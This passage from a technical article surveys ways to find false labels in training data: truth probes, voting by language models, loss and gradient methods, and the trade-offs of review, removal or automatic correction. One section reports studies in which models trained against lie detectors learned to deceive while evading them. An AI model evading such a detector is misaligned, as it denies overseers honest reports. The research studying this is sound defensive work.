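| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The existing labels were the benchmarks' correct answers for the first two tasks and ordinary annotators' judgements for the third. CCS did much worse, even though the researchers reported results from its best layer and used the correct answers to decide which end of its direction meant "true". ICM doesn't need this step because its labels are the words "True" and "False", which the model can already use.

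The TruthfulQA result is encouraging for label checking because popular myths are the errors that annotators are most likely to share. But TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so the model may have seen its answers during training. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this directly, although ICM also worked on data that the model could not have seen.

ICM fails when the labels depend on a concept the model doesn't connect with the task. The researchers built a dataset of paired poems and always labeled the one that mentioned the sun as "better". They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Output-based methods can also follow the wrong concept, as bootstrapped prompting did in Canavan and colleagues' tests on political statements.

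A developer could check a dataset by running ICM on the examples without their labels, then flagging the original labels that differ from ICM's. Wen and colleagues did not test this. They found that the search often got stuck on a poor solution when every example started with a label, so starting from the suspect labels might preserve their errors.

### Real errors found by asking models

Voting by language models, unlike probing, has been tested directly on real label errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models with four prompts each to recheck datasets whose labels record whether one text is consistent with another. For 160 examples from each dataset, they averaged the output probabilities and compared the resulting label with the original. Where the two differed, two experts judged the example without seeing either label.

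| Task | Labels the models rejected | Labels the experts found false | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. The experts reviewed only the labels that the models rejected, so the true error rates may be higher. When the models' average confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the rejected labels were wrong. Adding more models and prompts improved error detection.

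The experts were two of the paper's authors, so independent reviewers would have been better. The tasks also mostly required comparing two texts, and voting may work less well on questions that depend on recalling facts. Still, using outputs has a practical advantage, because it let the voters include GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot record. A developer with access to a strong closed model may find more errors by asking it than by probing a weaker open model.

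### Labels that are hard to fit

The older methods don't require a model that has already learned the subject. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) explains that most of them rely on mislabelled examples being harder to learn. Some flag labels with a high loss. Others track during training how far the given label's score exceeds the highest score for any other label. Confident learning, another common approach, trains classifiers on part of the data and compares their predictions with the labels in the rest.

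These methods can confuse rare examples with wrong ones, because a correct but unusual example can also be hard to learn. They also learn the pattern from the dataset itself, so, like a probe trained on the suspect labels, they can absorb the annotators' systematic mistakes. If only one question concerns Australia's capital, the rest of the dataset may contain nothing that contradicts the answer "Sydney". A language model or a truth probe can use knowledge from outside the dataset.

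The distinction is less clear when the classifier is a language model. Before any training on the dataset, a label's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so flagging high losses at that point is the same as checking output probabilities.

These methods also lose signal if the developer applies them too late in training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on photographs, about 40% of which annotators had mislabelled. By the end of training, the classifiers reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels, and the AUROC for detecting errors from the loss had fallen to between 0.73 and 0.76.

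Li and colleagues recovered much of the signal from the gradient, which records how training on an example would change each parameter. They ignored the gradient's size and compared its pattern with the average for each class. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", its gradient fits the dog average poorly, and changing the label to "cat" produces a gradient that fits the cat average better. This method had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the same photographs. In nine tests on text, it also did best among methods that use only the final model. The method may be harder to apply to true and false statements, because false statements about rivers and medicine have less in common than photographs of cats.

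### The missing test

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues came closest to testing probes on real label errors in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They looked for problems in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Their probes pointed to mislabelled sentences, and a panel of language models judged about 25% of the labels to be wrong. Ordinary logistic regression was as useful as probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. But the labels concerned grammar rather than truth, and language models, not experts, checked them. Those models could share the probed model's mistakes.

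A more decisive test would compare the methods on the same dataset:

1. Choose a real dataset of factual questions with labels from ordinary annotators, preferably one that the model has not seen in training.
2. Give every method the same verified answers, which it can use to fit a probe, set a threshold or fine-tune a copy of the model.
3. Have each method nominate the same number of labels for review, such as 500.
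4. Mix the nominated labels with a random sample of the others, and have experts recheck them without knowing the original labels or which method chose them.
5. Compare the share of each method's nominations that are false, with a separate count for common misconceptions.

The equal budgets stop a method from finding more errors by flagging more labels. The random sample gives an estimate of how many errors none of the methods found. The comparison should include a score that combines the probe with the model's outputs, since adding a probe could improve on the outputs alone even if the probe is less accurate than they are.

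The test would need to be large because the methods would often flag the same labels. Suppose the probe and the corrected margin each flag 500 labels and share 400 of them. If 20 of the 100 labels flagged only by the probe are false, and 15 of the 100 flagged only by the margin are, the difference of five could easily be chance. With the same proportions, each method would need to flag about 2,500 labels before the difference began to look like more than chance.

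## What should be done with a flagged label?

Even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms, because correct labels usually far outnumber false ones.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, of which 500 are false. A probe flags 80% of the false labels (its recall) and 10% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 400 false labels and 950 correct ones, so only 30% of its 1,350 flags are right. A probe with the same recall but a 1% false-alarm rate flags 400 false labels and 95 correct ones, so 81% of its 495 flags are right.

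The share of flags that are right is called precision:

precision = ρR / [ρR + (1 − ρ)F]

Here ρ is the share of labels that are false, R is the recall, and F is the false-alarm rate. Precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the probe stays the same.

| False labels in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 1,350 | 30% |
| 500 | 1% | 495 | 81% |
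| 100 | 10% | 1,070 | 7% |
| 100 | 1% | 179 | 45% |

A precision of 30% can still save a lot of work. When 500 labels are false, a reviewer finds one error in every 20 labels picked at random, compared with one in every 3.4 labels flagged by the first probe.

A stricter threshold lowers a probe's false-alarm rate but also makes it miss more errors. If the scores of true and false labels follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that catches 80% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate (an AUROC of about 0.93) would catch only 42% at a 1% rate. Catching 80% at a 1% rate requires an AUROC of about 0.99, which few of the probes described so far reached on anything harder than simple statements.

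The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of errors. Li and colleagues point out that the share of labels flagged equals the error rate times recall divided by precision. The second probe's 495 flags come close to the 500 actual errors only because its 95 false alarms nearly offset the 100 errors it misses.

### Errors that the model shares

These figures assume that the probe can detect any kind of error, but it can miss a popular myth that the model has learned too. Suppose 200 of the 500 false labels (40%) repeat errors the model has learned. The probe gives these labels high scores, so recall cannot exceed 60% unless the developer also flags high-scoring labels, most of which are correct.

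If the probe catches 80% of the other 300 errors, it finds 240, and its overall recall is 48%. After reviewers correct those, 260 errors remain. The model already believes 200 of them, so these shared errors have risen from 40% of the total to 77%. The dataset is more accurate, but running the same probe again would find little. The dataset would also be a misleading test of the model, which would get credit for 200 wrong answers.

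To estimate what fraction of the label errors the model shares, a developer needs errors found without the probe, for example by checking a random sample. If the probe scores 20 of 50 such errors as true, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. The probe may have misread the model on some of the 20, so the developer should also ask the model those questions. To find the shared errors, the developer needs a source other than the model, such as a reference work or an expert who knows the common misconceptions in the subject.

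### Four responses to a flag

According to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025), developers usually either discard a flagged label or have someone review it. They can also keep the label but give it less weight in training, or automatically replace it with the answer the model scores highest.

Assuming that reviewers are always right, the table compares these responses for a dataset of yes-or-no questions in which the probe caught 240 of the 500 errors. The figures for lower weight are shares of the total training weight, with each flagged label counting one-fifth as much as an unflagged one.

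| Response to every flag | Labels false afterwards, 10% false-alarm rate | Labels false afterwards, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Expert review | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Removal | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Lower weight | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Automatic correction | 12.1% | 3.6% |

Expert review gives the best result because it corrects the false labels and keeps the true ones. It also takes the most work, with 1,190 look-ups for the first column and 335 for the second.

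Removing flagged examples requires no reviewer, and experiments on photographs provide good evidence that it improves accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed the examples their gradient method had flagged and retrained the classifier, accuracy on test images rose in all 22 of their experiments with noisy labels, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The largest gains came where 60% of the labels were wrong, so a dataset with 5% false labels should gain less. On datasets without errors, the method removed at most 1.2% of the examples, and accuracy hardly changed.

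Removing a few correct labels may do more harm in a dataset of facts than in one of images, because a dataset may contain only one question about the city of Mâcon, while a photograph of a cat has thousands of near substitutes. Removal can also fall mainly on one group. Chibane and colleagues built a toy dataset in which one class made up 90% of the examples and the other 10%, and gave each class five wrong labels. The ten examples that an ordinary detector ranked as least trustworthy all came from the small class. Chibane and colleagues warn that a small class could disappear from a dataset filtered this way.

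Their remedy is calibration, which adjusts the classifier's confidence to match how often it is right. After calibration, the ten least trusted examples came from both classes. Their detectors learned from the dataset itself, which a truth probe on the base checkpoint does not, but the probe could also wrongly flag too many labels on obscure subjects. Before removing any labels, a developer should compare how often the probe flags each subject. If it flags 30% of the labels on French towns and 3% of the rest, someone should check a sample of the French ones first.

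Lower weight is a compromise. In the training loss, the developer multiplies each label's contribution by a weight wᵢ:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss for label i. A correct label about Mâcon then still teaches the model something, but so does a false one. None of the studies discussed here tested weights based on a truth probe, so a developer would have to choose the weight by experiment.

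### Why automatic correction copies the model

Automatic correction is the only response in the table that can make the dataset worse. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it fixes 240 false labels but turns 950 correct labels into false ones.

Suppose the developer uses a threshold of 0.5, which flags every label that differs from the probe's answer, and reverses every flagged yes-or-no label. All the labels then match the probe's answers, so the corrected dataset is exactly as accurate as the probe. In this example, accuracy falls from 95% to 87.9%.

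Automatically reversing flagged yes-or-no labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flags are right. When Nahum and colleagues used language models to recheck the labels in four tasks, experts judged that fewer than half of the flags were right in three of them, so reversing every flagged label would have made those three datasets less accurate.

Labels for questions with more than two possible answers are harder to correct, because the replacement for a false label can also be false. If a fraction q of false labels get the right replacement, correction reduces errors only when precision, the share of flagged labels that are actually false, exceeds 1/(1 + q). In Li and colleagues' image experiments, their method proposed the true class for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, with a median of 73%. Precision would have to exceed 58% at the median and 72% at the low end.

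Automatic correction does the most harm to true labels about new facts. Suppose 200 of the correct labels concern events after the model's training text ends, and the model still represents an outdated answer to 150 of those questions. Automatic correction could replace up to 150 correct labels with outdated answers. If it also fixed 240 ordinary errors, the dataset's overall accuracy would rise, hiding the damage. Labels on rare facts are also at risk, because the model has learned too little about them for the probe's score to be reliable.

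Automatically replacing flagged labels with what the model already represents defeats much of the purpose of collecting labels. The model learns little from a label that matches what it already represents. It could learn most from the labels that conflict with what it represents, but automatic correction replaces these whether they are annotators' mistakes or facts the model lacks.

A developer might try to avoid this by giving a language model a reliable source and asking it to correct the labels from that source. Two studies of models that grade answers suggest that this won't always work. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that graders given a reference answer tended to follow what they had learned in training when the two conflicted. The problem almost vanished when the reference agreed with what they had learned, so the graders were able to follow the procedure. In a similar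 case in *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-4o did not mark an answer as correct even though it matched the supplied text, because the text contradicted what the model had learned. A person should therefore check corrections that depend on recent or surprising information.

### The closest tested system

The closest tested system, from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), uses a lie detector to choose which of a model's responses get expensive labels. It is designed for preference data, where each label records which of two responses is better.

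They generated about 65,000 examples. Each has a prompt containing several facts, a question about them, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The labelling works as follows:

1. Expensive labellers, who can recognize the lies, label 5% of the examples.
2. The developer trains a logistic regression detector on those labels, using activations from the model's middle layer.
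3. The detector scores the responses in the remaining examples.
4. Flagged responses go to the expensive labellers, and cheap labellers, who prefer a lie they haven't noticed, judge the rest.
5. The model trains on the resulting preferences.

Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with a formula. It gives a truthful response a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the labellers prefer the truth is

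P(truth preferred) = e^(R_truth) / (e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie))

Labellers therefore prefer an undetected lie 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time. (The 2025 paper gives 5% for detected lies, but the rewards it uses imply 12%.) If the detector catches 80% of lies, labellers prefer the lie in about 24% of all pairs.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of the trained model's responses that were deceptive and went undetected fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Training a model on a detector's outputs can teach it to evade the detector as well as to be honest.

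False alarms were rare as long as the detector's training data resembled the data it had to check. At a 90% detection rate, they stayed below 3% in models with more than 1 billion parameters. They rose sharply when the data changed:

- With a detector trained on a different honesty dataset, the false-alarm rate in Alibaba's Qwen models exceeded 30% at a 90% detection rate.
- With a detector trained on other models' responses and applied to responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama itself, more than half of the truthful responses set it off at high detection rates.
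- Detectors trained on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements worked reasonably well on the deceptive responses, but with more false alarms than detectors trained on matching data.

If the probe still caught 90% of the false labels in the dataset of 10,000 but wrongly flagged 30% of the correct labels instead of 3%, the number of flags would rise from 735 to 3,300. The share of flags that are right would fall from 61% to 14%. These figures ignore shared errors.

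### Letting the detector decide

Both studies also tested a cheaper version that rejects flagged responses without review. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no significant increase in deception, and undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20% in both versions when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

Rejecting flagged responses without review was safer in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment than it would be in an ordinary dataset, because half of the responses were lies. If a detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful responses, 99% of its flags are correct when half of the responses are lies, but only 81% are correct when 5% of them are lies. The researchers measured the trained model's deception but not its wider abilities, so their result doesn't show how much useful information the rejected truthful responses contained.

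Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the number of expensive labels, which also applies to checking a dataset. If training the detector takes k false examples and the dataset has N labels, the number of reviews is

k/ρ + N[ρR + (1 − ρ)F]

The first term is the number of random reviews needed to find the false examples, and the second is the number of flags. With 30 false examples and the first probe above, the total is 600 + 1,350 = 1,950 reviews, which find about 400 errors if the model shares none of them. The same number of random reviews would find about 98.

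When errors are rare, finding enough of them to train a detector can take more expensive labels than checking its flags. In Cundy and Gleave's example, 10% of 120,000 responses are lies. Training the detector on 300 lies instead of 3,000 raises its false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% but cuts the total from 40,680 expensive labels to 18,000. A truth probe can avoid much of this labeling by training on easy statements from elsewhere, though the results on changed data suggest that it will then raise more false alarms.

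### Lies and false labels

Detecting a model's lies is easier than finding false labels with a probe. Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the prompt. The model has just read that information, so the lie can be detected even if the model didn't learn the fact in training or shares a misconception with the annotators. A label that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia comes with no such information. A 99% detection rate for lies therefore doesn't show how many false labels a probe will catch.

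Lying is also an attempt to mislead, while an annotator who enters a false label has usually made an honest mistake. A detector trained on lies may respond to signs of concealment, such as an evasive tone, that honest mistakes lack. Cundy and Gleave found that their detector's scores mostly depended on whether a response was true, even when they rewrote it as a poem or in Russian. But a false response that used words common in the truthful ones, such as "unfortunately", scored only 0.07, compared with above 0.99 for the original lie.

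### Setting the threshold from a few confirmed errors

A developer often has thousands of labels that are probably right and only a handful of confirmed errors. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether such data is enough to train a probe. They took one to ten examples of what they wanted to find, either spam emails or dishonest answers, and compared training with equally few ordinary examples to training with many, up to 1,750.

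The many ordinary examples raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 examples of the target, the advantage almost disappeared. It also did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points.

A few confirmed errors can help train a probe if the developer also uses many correct labels, but they are not enough to show how well a threshold works. Tyagi and Heimersheim report recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but they chose that threshold on the same test set they scored, not in advance. Half of their test examples were spam or dishonest, so a flag would be right less often in a mostly correct dataset. They also kept only the examples where the model knew the right answer, which excludes label errors that the model shares.

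Verified correct labels can be used to estimate a threshold's false-alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 fall below the threshold, the rate is about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. For the 9,500 correct labels in the example, that interval corresponds to about 45 to 175 false alarms. The verified labels should come from the same dataset, because a threshold set on other text may give many more false alarms. Setting the threshold on the dataset's unchecked labels would put it too low, because the false labels among them would be concentrated at the lowest scores.

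A handful of confirmed errors is far too few to estimate recall. If the threshold catches four of five known errors, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. If it catches 40 of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. The estimate should exclude errors that the probe helped to find, because they make its recall look too high. A random check of about 1,050 labels from the example would give the developer roughly 1,000 correct labels to set the threshold and 50 false ones to estimate recall, including errors that the model shares.

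If that takes too much work, the developer can do without a fixed threshold. Reviewers start with the lowest-scoring labels and move up in batches of, say, 100, stopping when a batch contains too few errors to justify the effort. This requires no estimate of recall. Reviewers should still check a small random sample of the labels they didn't reach, because this method doesn't show how many errors remain.

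### Screening for traits with persona vectors

A developer can also screen a dataset for what it might do to the model's character. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, describe a method for finding traits such as a tendency to flatter users or make up facts. They prompt a model to show the trait and then avoid it, and subtract the average activations of the second set of responses from those of the first. The resulting direction, called a persona vector, is a difference of means like the one used for truth probes.

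To screen a dataset before training, they measure how far each training answer lies along this direction and subtract the position of the model's own answer to the same question:

difference = v · h(training answer) − v · h(model's own answer)

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and h is the average activation over the answer. If the training answer measures 3 along v and the model's own answer measures 1, the difference is 2, so training on that answer should push the model towards the trait. Chen and colleagues found that the average difference over a dataset predicted how strongly the trait appeared after training, and that the method could also pick out individual examples.

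Persona vectors could complement a truth probe by identifying datasets whose answers are evasive or flattering, even when accurate. They are less suited to finding false labels, because a calm, plausible mistake may not show any of the traits they measure. They are also a limited warning about training on falsehoods, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the vectors respond to false answers but do not predict which datasets will make a model misaligned.
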